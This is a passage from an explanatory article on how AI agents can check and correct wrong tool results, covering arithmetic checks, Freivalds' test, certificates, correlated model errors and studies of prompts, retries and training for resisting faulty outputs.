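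A more informative comparison keeps the questions and evidence the same and changes what the earlier step passes on. The table shows how many final answers Qwen3-8B got right.

| What the earlier step passes on | BoolQ (of 1,000) | StrategyQA (of 480) | MMLU mathematics (of 314) | HotpotQA (of 512) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial answers, before new evidence | 709 | 313 | 281 | 245 |
| Candidates and probabilities only | 781 | 320 | 282 | 242 |
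| A short text summary of the evidence | 825 | 352 | 285 | 254 |
| Full LProp | 840 | 361 | 287 | 263 |

Probabilities helped a lot on BoolQ but hardly at all elsewhere. A text summary of at most 128 tokens achieved at least half of LProp's improvement on every benchmark and almost 90 percent of it on BoolQ. Summaries are also more practical, because any agent can write one, while LProp needs access to the model's hidden states and new training for each model. Both models tested were small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

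LProp can't add a candidate later, so if the correct total isn't on the original list, new evidence can lower the agent's confidence but can't lead it to the right answer.

Neither method can measure a tool's reliability by examining the model because, as Lin and colleagues point out, a tool's noise comes from outside the model. If the search engine returned only the outdated price list, all ten of UProp's sampled runs would probably return $816, and LProp might never include $876 among its candidates.

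## Which checks can expose a wrong result?

Checking the result itself can sometimes reveal a fault in the tool that sampling the model's answers ten times can't. The simplest checks take one line of arithmetic, and the most laborious redo the whole task by a different method.

### Sign, size, units and digits

When the calculator returns $816 for 24 boxes at $36.50 each, the agent can check whether the number has the properties any correct total must have, even if it doesn't know the correct total.

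| Check | What the total must satisfy | Does $816 pass? | A wrong total that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | it is positive | yes | $816 |
| Units | boxes × dollars per box gives dollars | yes | any amount in dollars |
| Last digit | in cents, 24 × 3,650 ends in 0 | yes | $816 |
| Size | it lies between 24 × $36 = $864 and 24 × $37 = $888 | no | $866 |
| Remainder | in cents, it leaves 3 when divided by 9 | no | $867 |

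The size check works here because the bounds are tight. Rougher bounds of 20 × $30 and 30 × $40 would give a range of $600 to $1,200, which includes $816, so the check would miss the error. The units check misses it however precise the numbers are, but catches mistakes such as dividing the price by the number of boxes instead of multiplying.

The remainder check works because a number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder when divided by 9. The digits of 24 add up to 6, and those of 3,650 add up to 14, which leaves 5, so the product must leave the same remainder as 6 × 5 = 30, which is 3. The digits of 81,600 add up to 15, which leaves 6, so the total is wrong. Checks like this are old. In *Certifying Algorithms* (2010), McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues note that al-Khwarizmi's book on algebra already described a partial check on multiplication.

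If wrong answers were random, about one in nine would pass the remainder check. But swapping two digits always changes a number by a multiple of 9, so $867 passes, and it passes the other four checks too. Dividing by 11 catches the error, because 87,600 cents leaves a remainder of 7 and 86,700 cents leaves 9. An error that passes both remainder checks must be a multiple of 99 cents.

All these checks test the calculation the agent has in mind. If the agent misread the order as 42 boxes, it would also work out the bounds and remainders for 42 boxes, and the wrong total would pass. Remainders also can't be used to check results that the tool has rounded.

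### Checking without redoing the work

Calling the calculator again is a poor check, since faulty software usually makes the same mistake twice. Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, developed a theory of better ones. In their definition, as McConnell and colleagues summarise it, a checker may use random numbers and may run the program on other inputs. It has two duties, and must perform each with high probability:

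- If the program is right on every input, the checker accepts the result.
- If the program is wrong on the input in question, the checker rejects the result.

If the program is right on this input but wrong on some others, the checker may accept or reject the result. A rejection therefore means the program has a fault somewhere, even if this result is correct.

Freivalds' test, named after the Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Mārtiņš Freivalds, is a checker for matrix products. A matrix is a grid of numbers. To find an entry of the product AB, one takes a row of A and a column of B, multiplies them term by term and adds up the results. Suppose an agent asks a tool to multiply A and B, and the tool returns C:

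A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], B = [[2, 0], [1, 2]], C = [[4, 4], [10, 9]]

The last entry should be 3 × 0 + 4 × 2 = 8, not 9. To test C without computing AB, the agent picks a random vector r of zeros and ones. It multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares the answer with C times r. If C is correct, the two must be equal. There are only four possible vectors here:

| r | Br | A(Br) | Cr | Error exposed? |
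|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | no |
| (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | no |
| (0, 1) | (0, 2) | (4, 8) | (4, 9) | yes |
| (1, 1) | (2, 3) | (8, 18) | (8, 19) | yes |

The vector (1, 0) picks out the first column, where C is correct, so it misses the error. The vector (0, 1) picks out the second column and exposes it.

A random vector misses an error at most half the time, whatever the size of the matrices. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has at least one entry that isn't zero, say dᵢⱼ in row i and column j. The test misses the error only if every entry of Dr is zero, and entry i is

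dᵢⱼ·rⱼ + (terms that depend on the other entries of r)

Suppose the agent has chosen all the other entries of r and now picks rⱼ. Changing rⱼ from 0 to 1 changes the sum by dᵢⱼ, which isn't zero, so at most one of the two choices can make the sum zero. Since the agent picks 0 or 1 with equal probability, the chance of a miss is at most 1/2. With k vectors chosen independently, the chance that all of them miss is at most 2⁻ᵏ, which is less than one in a thousand for ten vectors and about one in a million for twenty.

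The test takes little computation because it never multiplies two matrices together. Multiplying two n × n matrices the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications of numbers, while each of the three steps in the test, Br, A(Br) and Cr, takes only n². For n = 1,000, that is a billion multiplications for the product and 3 million for each vector, so testing with twenty vectors takes 6 percent as many multiplications as recomputing the product. For 2 × 2 matrices the test saves nothing, since the product takes 8 multiplications and one vector takes 12.

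The vector has to be random, because an agent that always used (1, 0) would never notice an error in the second column. In *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification*, Mascagni, Ji and Li (2017) draw the entries from a normal distribution instead of using zeros and ones, and find that every pattern of errors has some chance of being detected.

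Rounding can make A(Br) and Cr differ slightly even when C is as accurate as the computer allows, so the checker needs a tolerance. It will reject correct results if the tolerance is too tight and miss small errors if it is too loose. Turmon, Granat and colleagues study this problem for matrix and Fourier calculations in *Tests and Tolerances for High-Performance Software-Implemented Fault Detection*. In *Software Reliability via Run-Time Result Checking*, Wasserman and Blum (1997) give a simple checker for real-number calculations of the same kind.

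### Asking the same tool a different question

An agent can sometimes get a right answer out of a tool that is wrong on only a few inputs. McConnell and colleagues describe a method for addition, in which a random number r turns x + y into (x + r) + (y − r). The same idea works for multiplication. If the agent splits 24 into 17 + 7 and 36.50 into 26.50 + 10, it can ask the calculator for four other products:

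17 × 26.50 + 17 × 10 + 7 × 26.50 + 7 × 10 = 450.50 + 170 + 185.50 + 70 = 876

If the calculator fails only on rare pairs of numbers, and 24 and 36.50 happen to be such a pair, the four new products will probably be right and their sum will show that $816 is wrong. But if the calculator makes every product about 7 percent too small, the four new products will be too small by the same proportion, and their sum will be $816 again.

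An agent can check a claim stated in words by also asking the model about the opposite claim. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses pairs such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and the agent can see this without knowing which is true. The check misses the error if the model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because those answers are consistent. Gorbett and colleagues found that contradictions exposed 30 to 78 percent of the false claims that two models both accepted on four datasets, after correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes.

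### Certificates

A tool can also return a certificate, extra output that lets a simpler program confirm the answer. McConnell and colleagues call a program a certifying algorithm if it returns a certificate with every answer. They add that it should be easy for the user to see why the certificate proves the answer.

A satisfying assignment is the simplest kind. Suppose the café owner has to put Ana, Ben and Cal on the morning or the afternoon shift. Ana and Ben can't work together, and neither can Ben and Cal. A satisfiability solver returns "satisfiable" with an assignment that puts Ana and Cal on the morning shift and Ben on the afternoon shift. Anyone can confirm the answer by checking each condition, however complicated the solver is.

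If Ana and Cal fall out as well, the solver answers "unsatisfiable", and there is no assignment to inspect. The solver has to return a proof instead. Write a, b and c for "Ana, Ben or Cal works in the morning". Each quarrel gives two conditions, for example "a or b" (they aren't both on afternoons) and "not a or not b" (they aren't both on mornings). A proof then takes five steps:

1. "a or b" and "not b or not c" give "a or not c".
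2. "a or not c" and "a or c" give "a".
3. "not a or not b" and "b or c" give "not a or c".
4. "not a or c" and "not a or not c" give "not a".
5. "a" and "not a" contradict each other.

Every step uses the same rule: if one condition contains a statement and another contains its negation, at least one of the other parts of those two conditions must be true. A program can check the proof using only this rule and the original conditions. Satisfiability solvers can write such proofs automatically, often with a few more rules. However, a proof can be vastly longer than the problem, whereas an assignment is only as long as the list of variables.

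This problem also has a shorter certificate, which McConnell and colleagues use as their first example. The three quarrels form a loop, Ana–Ben–Cal–Ana, and the shifts would have to alternate around it, which is impossible with an odd number of people. The owner only needs to know that this rota contains such a loop, not that every impossible rota of this kind does.

Optimisation solvers also need to prove that no other solution is better. In the corrected coffee problem, the owner wants at least 100 boxes, of which at least a quarter are decaf, and the solver returns 75 regular and 25 decaf for $3,737.50. Checking that this order meets both requirements is easy, but it doesn't prove that no other order is better. The check is still worth doing because solvers can return answers that break the requirements. McConnell and colleagues report that version 4.2 of Mathematica, asked for the smallest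 x that satisfies both x = 1 and x = 2, returned 2, although no number satisfies both.

To show that no cheaper order exists, the solver can return a dual solution, which is a multiplier for each constraint. Here the multipliers are 37.375 for the number of boxes and 3.5 for the decaf requirement, which one can write as 0.75d − 0.25r ≥ 0. The cost of any order is

36.50r + 40d = 37.375(r + d) + 3.5(0.75d − 0.25r)

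The first bracket is at least 100 and the second is at least 0, so every permitted order costs at least $3,737.50. The solver's order costs exactly that, so no permitted order is cheaper. The agent can verify this with a few multiplications, without information about how the solver found the multipliers.

The proof is less complete when amounts must be whole numbers. If the supplier sold coffee only in crates of ten boxes, the best order would be 70 boxes of regular and 30 of decaf, for $3,755. The same multipliers would then show only that this order costs at most $17.50 more than the cheapest one. A solver would need further reasoning to prove that no cheaper order exists.

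Some certificates also depend on an assumption about the input. Suppose an agent uses binary search, which requires a sorted list, to look for 105 in the invoice numbers 103, 109, 105 and 112. The search looks in the middle, finds 109 and continues to the left. It reports that 105 isn't there, and its certificate is that 103 and 109 are neighbours, so a sorted list couldn't contain 105. But this list isn't sorted, and 105 is the third entry. The certificate proves only that either 105 is missing or the list is out of order.

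Certificates are useful well beyond these examples, and in 2010 McConnell and colleagues knew of more than a hundred certifying algorithms. Two of those colleagues, Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, had turned to the method after a program in their software library, LEDA, wrongly reported that some networks couldn't be drawn without crossing lines. The program had answered only "no", which gave users nothing to check.

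The checking program can also have bugs, as Lean's kernel did. *Does Your Result Checker Really Check?* (2004) describes using formal methods to examine LEDA's checkers, and one of its case studies revealed an error in the logic. Still, a checker is usually far shorter than the program whose results it tests, so it is easier to get right.

### Was it the right problem?

A certificate confirms the answer to the problem as stated. It can never show that the agent stated the right problem. In the original version of the coffee problem, the agent required decaf to be a quarter of the regular boxes instead of a quarter of all boxes, and the solver returned 80 regular and 20 decaf for $3,720. That answer has a perfect certificate too:

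36.50r + 40d = 37.20(r + d) + 2.80(d − 0.25r)

The first bracket is at least 100 and the second is at least 0, so $3,720 is the lowest cost for the problem the agent wrote, but the owner still gets too little decaf.

To catch this, the agent has to check the order against the owner's sentence, "At least a quarter of the boxes must be decaf," and not against its own formula, which the order satisfies. Only 20 of the 100 boxes are decaf, so the agent can tell that the order is wrong without knowing the right one.

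Substituting the answer back exposes a missing or weakened requirement, but not one that is too strict. If the agent had required half the boxes to be decaf, the solver would have returned 50 of each for $3,825. That order meets everything the owner asked for but costs $87.50 more than necessary. The agent can look for such errors by testing its formulas on an order that it knows to be acceptable, such as 70 regular and 30 decaf, which will violate the formulas only if they are too strict. It can also test an order that the owner would refuse, to check whether the formulas are too loose.

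Another check is to formalise the problem twice and compare the versions. A solver can search for an order that one version allows and the other forbids. For the two decaf constraints, it would find 80 regular and 20 decaf, and the agent could then check which version fits the owner's sentence. This is much easier than spotting a fault in a single formula.

The method predates language models. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes a project led by Ramamoorthy in which two independent formal specifications of the same software were compared mathematically before anyone wrote the programs. In another project, one person wrote all three specifications, each in a different language, so any misunderstanding could easily have ended up in all of them. An agent that formalises a request twice in the same conversation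 has the same problem.

### When two sources agree

Checking a result by getting it again from elsewhere works for almost any tool, including search engines and sub-agents, which return no certificates. How much it helps depends on how often both sources are wrong together. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, Gorbett and colleagues give the probability as

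P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁))·√(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two sources are each wrong 10 percent of the time, the probability that both are wrong is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. The table applies this formula to yes-or-no questions, where two wrong answers always agree.

| Correlation | Both wrong | Sources disagree | Wrong, when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% | 18% | 1.2% |
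| 0.5 | 5.5% | 9% | 6.0% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 10% |

If a second source copies the first source half of the time and otherwise works independently, their errors have a correlation of 0.5. When each source is wrong 10 percent of the time, the chance that both are wrong is half of 10 percent plus half of 1 percent, or 5.5 percent. Disagreement then exposes only 45 percent of the first source's errors, compared with 90 percent if the two were independent.

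Agreement between two independent sources is better evidence for a number or a name than for a yes-or-no answer, because independent sources would seldom make the same mistake in a number or a name. But sources that share a cause of error often produce the same wrong value.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Engineers once hoped to make software safer by having separate teams write the same program and choosing the output by majority vote. In a study published in 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the underlying assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities, who were told not to discuss the work, each wrote a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests, and then ran on a million random cases alongside a carefully checked reference program.

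Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the cases, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on about 126 cases. On two cases, eight programs failed together.

Some of the shared mistakes came from the mathematics. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. Three points lie on a line when the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed in every case where the second did.

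Knight and Leveson tested one small application and concluded only that voting may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless. They also ruled out the specification as the cause, since an earlier experiment had exposed its ambiguities. Some parts of a problem are harder than others, and different people get them wrong in similar ways.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They used 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the initial tests. Shared failures occurred on 429 of a million cases, while about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake again concerned geometry. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle through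 all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one program failed 10,469 times, and without it the average for single programs would have been about 173. Most of the improvement therefore came from outvoting one bad program. The worst groups of three failed on 419 cases, because at least two of their members were wrong on the same case.

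### Models that share their mistakes

Language models share errors on other tasks too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random choices. More accurate models had more errors in common, even if they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the 90.5 percent of the best single model.

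Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much evidence a panel of models provides. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, which gives an effective number of independent votes of

n_eff = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Adding more such models would never raise the effective number of independent judges above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99 percent of the time. Agreement was still informative, since the panel was right only 72 percent of the time overall. But Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, and on sentences that people disagree about, some of the models' shared "errors"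 may be reasonable readings.

Voting among programs benefits more from using different models than from rewording the prompt. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among three programs achieved 27 percent of the gain expected if the programs failed independently when one model wrote all three, and 44 percent when different models wrote them. Using different prompts raised the share only from 41 to 44 percent.

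Whether the second model comes from another family seems to matter less. Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 open-weight models by training classifiers on their internal activity to judge whether claims were true. With one type of classifier, the correlation between errors fell from 0.36 for models in the same family to 0.26 for models in different families, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type, that share rose slightly. The models' accuracy mattered at least as much as the differences between them.

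With three or more sources, even the correlations between pairs don't determine how often all of them fail together, as *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) points out. On a set of mathematics problems, all the models tested failed together on about 5 percent of the questions. On a set of 130 graduate-level science questions, all 52 models never failed together. An agent therefore can't assume that the rate of shared failure in one subject holds in another.

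### Ten pages, one source

Search results can be even less independent than models. Suppose the café's agent finds ten web pages that list coffee at $34 a box, but all ten copied the figure from the supplier's old price list, so the agent has only one piece of evidence. If the list has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, there is a 10 percent chance that all ten pages are wrong. Three pages that each found the price independently, with the same error rate, would all be wrong only 0.1 percent of the time.

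A matching price alone isn't enough to tell whether several pages copied it or each have it right. If the pages also misspell the supplier's name in the same way, repeat the same sentence or give the same out-of-date product code, they probably have a common source. Pages without such similarities may still have a common source, because a page can copy a fact and reword it.

Tracing a claim back to its source is usually more useful than collecting more copies of it. The agent could look for a date on the supplier's own price list, or compare the price with last week's invoice. The invoice is a better second source than another web page because it shows what the supplier actually charged.

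## What makes agents check and correct results in practice?

Last week's invoice can help the café's agent correct an outdated coffee price only if the agent opens it and then changes its answer. Developers have tried to encourage both steps with prompts, second attempts, reliability labels, further training and a second model that monitors the first.

Evaluations of each method should measure both how often the agent still accepts wrong results and how well it performs when the tool is right. An agent that ignores every tool result never accepts a wrong one, but it performs badly when the tool is right. On the factual questions that Yang and colleagues used, ignoring the search engine would lower accuracy from 94 percent to the 53 percent that models reach from memory.

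Suppose a method prevents g percentage points of adopted errors when the tool is wrong, but costs c points of accuracy when the tool is right. If the tool's reliability is r, the method raises overall accuracy only if

(1 − r)·g > r·c, or 1 − r > c / (g + c)

So the method helps only if the tool is wrong more often than c/(g + c). The actual threshold is probably higher, because the formula counts every prevented error as a correct answer, but an agent that rejects a wrong result of $816 can still report another wrong one, such as $866.

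### Prompts that ask for doubt

In 2024, Sun and colleagues added warnings to their broken-calculator test. One was a disclaimer that the tool "can sometimes give incorrect answers", with a request to verify the result. Another was a checklist covering the sign, the size, the last digit and then all the digits. The table shows accuracy with the broken calculator.

| Model | No warning | Disclaimer | Checklist | Best score without a calculator |
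|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 23% | 53% | 46% | 85% |
| Command-R | 16% | 14% | 14% | 63% |
| Command-R+ | 57% | 76% | 81% | 77% |
| GPT-4 | 76% | 82% | 85% | 90% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 84% | 90% | 87% | 90% |

The disclaimer raised GPT-3.5's score by 30 points, and the score reached 81 percent when the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning. But these scores cover only wrong results, so Sun and colleagues also asked the models to accept or reject 600 results, half of them correct. After a warning, GPT-3.5 and Command-R rejected many of the correct ones. The larger models accepted wrong results about as often as they rejected correct ones.

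Yang and colleagues tested three instructions on six newer models: compare tool results with the model's own knowledge and the task's constraints ("compare"), investigate conflicts with more tool calls ("verify"), and report conflicts and explain the answer ("disclose"). Each cell gives accuracy when tool results were correct, then the adoption rate for plausible or smaller errors.

| Tool | No instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
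|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | 94.2% / 75.4% | 90.9% / 67.6% | 94.2% / 70.0% | 93.3% / 72.0% |
| Sub-agent | 68.1% / 39.0% | 63.7% / 29.3% | 69.9% / 35.2% | 66.4% / 38.0% |
| Code executor | 99.8% / 40.2% | 100.0% / 31.2% | 99.9% / 30.4% | 99.9% / 38.6% |

"Compare" prevented the most errors with search and sub-agents, but it also made the models doubt correct results. By the formula above, it would do more good than harm with those tools only if at least about 30 percent of their results were wrong. "Verify" prevented somewhat fewer errors there but did not have this drawback. "Disclose" barely changed the adoption rate, though a warning can help the user even when the answer is wrong.

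The test made it hard for "verify" to succeed, because new searches returned more edited pages and rerunning a program gave the same wrong number. A model could still have found the code executor's fault by asking for a sum whose answer it already knew, since the software altered every number.

Small models can lose more accuracy from such prompts than they gain. When Varlamov and colleagues warned Llama 3.1 8B that its tool might be unreliable, the model kept its correct answer against a wrong result 13 points more often, but it followed a correct result 7 points less often when its own answer was wrong. The net effect depends on how often each situation occurs. The model could answer only about 30 percent of the questions alone. If its tool were right 90 percent of the time and their errors were independent, only the model would be right on 3 percent of questions, and only the tool would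 be right on 63 percent. The warning would then change overall accuracy by 0.03 × 13 − 0.63 × 7, a loss of about 4 points.

When another prompt let the model withhold its answer and report the disagreement, the share of correct results it followed fell from 88 to 24 percent.

### Why one instruction changed nothing

Kraishan added a line to the prompts of two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, asking them to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was what they expected. This made no clear difference. The share of faults they noticed rose by 0.6 percentage points for one version and 2.5 for the other, and both increases could be due to chance. The share of silent errors noticed fell from 60.6 to 59.6 percent.

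Kraishan suggests that a general instruction becomes less effective in the middle of a task. Sun and colleagues' models judged a single result on request, while Kraishan's agents also had a plan to follow. None of these experiments tested the same instruction in both settings. Zhu and colleagues' warning did help agents recover from silent errors in multi-step tasks, so the setting can't be the whole explanation, although their prompt also told agents how to recover.

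The wording may matter too. Sun and colleagues told the agent that the tool could be wrong, while Kraishan only asked about its expectations, and an agent that doesn't know roughly what the answer should be will rarely find a wrong result surprising. These studies haven't compared the two wordings on the same tasks. But wording can have odd effects. When Varlamov and colleagues removed a sentence saying that the tool couldn't be called again, Llama 3.1 8B followed correct results 9 points less often and was no better at resisting wrong ones.

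Kraishan may also have missed a modest improvement. Each prompt had at most 96 runs with a silent error, too few to rule out a gain as large as the 4 to 10 points from "verify".

An instruction may change how agents respond to a failure without helping them notice it. Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value. Wrong answers stated as fact fell from 17.3 to 13.7 percent of runs, and the share of correct answers hardly changed. The rate of wrong answers stated as fact fell from 15 to 6 percent when the system denied access to a file, but rose from 38 to 40 percent when the tool returned partial data. The difference between these two cases supports the idea that the instruction changed agents' responses but didn't help them notice failures, though Kaynar and colleagues didn't directly measure whether agents noticed.

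### Trying again

*When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) introduces ToxicBench, a benchmark that measures checking a result separately from recovering the right answer. Agents answer questions about small data tables, such as which store had the highest revenue. In the altered version of a task, the tool runs normally, but software edits the result before the agent receives it, for example by attaching Store B's $450,000 to Store A. The table stays unchanged, so the agent can still find the right answer. Each altered run has a matching clean run with the same question, data, model and agent software.

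The altered results lowered a GPT model's success rate on 118 tasks from 99 to 67 percent in one agent framework, from 98 to 59 percent in another and from 92 to 66 percent in a third. These figures include the 14 to 26 percent of runs in which the altered result never reached the agent.

An agent counts as checking if, after receiving a wrong result, it makes a new tool call that produces relevant evidence. Saying "verified" isn't enough. It counts as recovering if it gives the correct final answer after either checking or spotting the problem without a new call.

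When the tool returned a total of the wrong size, agents checked in only 21 percent of the runs where they received it and recovered in 22 percent. For outdated column descriptions, they checked in 67 percent and recovered in 65 percent. These rates are averages across nine combinations of model and framework. The software altered only one result per run, so checking the data again usually gave the right answer.

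Tao and Yin then compared four procedures on the same 118 tasks, using Claude Haiku 4.5. If there was a second run, they took its answer as the final one.

| Procedure | What the second run receives | Success with an altered result | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single run | – | 89% | 17 s |
| Plain second attempt | only the original question | 100% | 36 s |
| Verification | the first answer, marked as untrusted, and a request to check the data | 90% | 34 s |
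| Verification with checklist | the same, plus a list covering units, filters, labels and so on | 97% | 40 s |

The plain second attempt beat the single run by 11 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 6 to 17 points. It also seemed to beat verification, but the automatic scoring may explain that difference. On 20 further tasks, verification got 80 percent under automatic scoring, but human annotators gave both it and the plain second attempt 100 percent, and the single run 80 percent. In an earlier set of 20 tasks, annotators gave all four procedures 85 percent. So a second attempt probably helps, and explicitly asking for verification has no clear advantage over it.

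The second attempt was easy to get right because the software altered only the first suitable result across both runs. Once the first run had received the error, the second received correct data whether or not the agent tried to verify anything. If the café's calculator returned 816 once and 876 every time after that, calling it again would be enough to correct the error.

Tao and Yin tested this explanation on 24 questions about public data on penguins, cars and bicycle hire. After a first run gave a wrong result, the agent either started from scratch or reviewed that run with the wrong result still in the conversation. When the second run received correct data, 48 of 48 fresh attempts and 47 of 48 reviews succeeded. When it received altered data again, none of the 96 second runs succeeded. Success in this test therefore depended almost entirely on whether the data was correct, and starting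 over worked about as well as reviewing.

In another set of 1,572 runs, the software altered each suitable result with a probability between 25 and 100 percent. Agents checked the evidence and still gave the wrong answer in 101 of these runs. In 78 of those, every relevant check had also returned altered data. In the other 23, at least one check returned unaltered data, though not necessarily enough to correct the answer.

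Getting the answer another way worked better than repeating a call. A simple script that read the original rows instead of requesting the summary again found the right answer in all 108 single-table tasks where the alteration had taken effect, even when the alteration was repeated. It succeeded in only two of 11 tasks that combined tables, because the software also altered the original rows in those tasks.

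Many everyday faults, such as a bug in a solver, a badly written constraint or an outdated price page, will usually produce the same wrong result next time. Retrying works well for temporary faults, but for persistent ones the agent has to rewrite the problem or find another source.

### Reliability labels

A tool's provider could also label its results. Yang and colleagues attached labels to search results containing plausible errors and told six models to consider the labels when choosing what to believe.

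| Label | Adoption rate |
|---|---|
| None | 75.4% |
| Source: Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X | 71.1–72.4% |
| Reliability 0.95 | 73.7% |
| Reliability 0.10 | 71.5% |
| Reliability "High" | 74.9% |
| Reliability "Low" | 70.3% |

The label "Low" reduced adoption in all six models, but only by 5 points on average. Lowering the stated reliability from 0.95 to 0.10 changed adoption by just 2 points. If the models had taken 0.10 as the chance that a result was correct, they would have rejected far more results. Some of the reduction also had little to do with which label was used. GPT-OSS-20B's adoption rate fell from 81 percent to between 67 and 75 percent with every label, including "High".

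The labels appeared only on wrong results, so the experiment doesn't reveal how many correct ones a "Low" label would make an agent reject.

### Training models to resist wrong results

Yang and colleagues also trained three models on factual questions with artificial search results, using several common methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate successful runs. One version included runs that resisted a wrong result.
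- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same wrong result and teaches the model to prefer the one that resists it.
- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, rewards correct answers whether the search result is right or wrong.

Each cell gives accuracy with correct search results, then the adoption rate for plausible errors.

| Model | Before training | Supervised, with resistance examples | DPO | GRPO |
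|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 92.8% / 83.1% | 90.7% / 78.6% | 91.1% / 78.4% | 92.1% / 80.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94.5% / 68.8% | 85.6% / 78.6% | 93.8% / 67.4% | 94.7% / 71.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.5% / 67.2% | 91.9% / 71.6% | 95.2% / 66.1% | 95.5% / 68.1% |

Only DPO lowered adoption in all three models, by 1 to 5 points, but it also slightly lowered accuracy when results were correct. By the formula above, DPO would help overall only if at least a fifth to a third of results were wrong, depending on the model. Supervised fine-tuning made GPT-OSS-20B worse on both measures, even though the training examples demonstrated the desired behavior.

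Steering changes a model's hidden states while it writes, without retraining it. Yang and colleagues took the average difference between the states that followed wrong and correct results from the code executor, then added a multiple of it to the model's states as it solved new arithmetic problems. A small multiple made Qwen3-30B adopt fewer wrong results and answer more accurately, with no loss of accuracy when the tool was right. GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 4 31B also adopted fewer wrong results, but their accuracy didn't rise to match, so they must often have replaced the tool's wrong number with another wrong answer. The largest positive multiple made all three models less accurate even when the tool was right.

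Varlamov and colleagues had more success with small models. They trained four models to keep the correct answer when the tool was wrong and follow the tool when it was right, then tested each model on questions it hadn't trained on. To succeed, a model had to keep significantly more of its correct answers, with no statistically significant drop in how often it followed a correct tool. This standard rules out methods that obviously work by making the model distrust the tool in general, but it could miss a small drop in how often the model follows a correct tool. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

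| Model | Supervised: kept correct answers | Supervised: followed a correct tool | DPO: kept correct answers | DPO: followed a correct tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +14.3 | no clear change | +5.8 | no clear change |
| Gemma 2 9B | +17.0 | +5.6 | +9.3 | no clear change |
| Qwen2.5 7B | no improvement | +5.9 | no clear change | no clear change |
| Mistral 7B | +41.8 | −27.6 | +6.0 | −4.5 |

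Llama and Gemma met the standard with both methods, while Qwen and Mistral failed with both. Supervised training gave Mistral the largest gain in the table in resisting wrong results, 41.8 points, but also made it ignore its tools much more often, including when they were right. Gemma improved on both counts, so it must have become better at telling right from wrong results. Gemma and Llama still gave up about seven in ten of their correct answers after supervised training. Only Gemma with supervised training met the standard under all three wordings of the instructions.

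Training also made models withhold answers less often. After a message that the tool was unavailable, Llama abstained 84 percent of the time before supervised training and 70 percent after. Mistral's rate fell from 74 to 16 percent. Of the 20 combinations of a model with a prompt or training method, 19 reduced abstention after tool errors or on questions without an answer.

Abstaining less after a tool error can help when the model knows the answer without the tool. Llama abstained less and gave its own correct answer more often when the error was "permission denied" instead of "service unavailable". But it also abstained less on questions it couldn't answer, so the user would receive more unsupported guesses.

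### Learning to recover from error messages

Training can help a lot when a tool's failure is visible. In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) trained models on more than 50,000 runs containing failures such as timeouts and malformed responses. GPT-5 wrote the recovery steps, such as retrying, reformatting the request or switching tools. During a new task, PALADIN also matches any error it detects to the closest of about 55 stored examples and carries out that example's recovery action.

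| Model | Recovery rate before training | After training, without the examples | After training, with the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.8% | 61.4% | 89.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 37.7% | 73.3% | 94.7% |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.9% | 81.2% | 96.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.8% | 48.6% | 79.8% |

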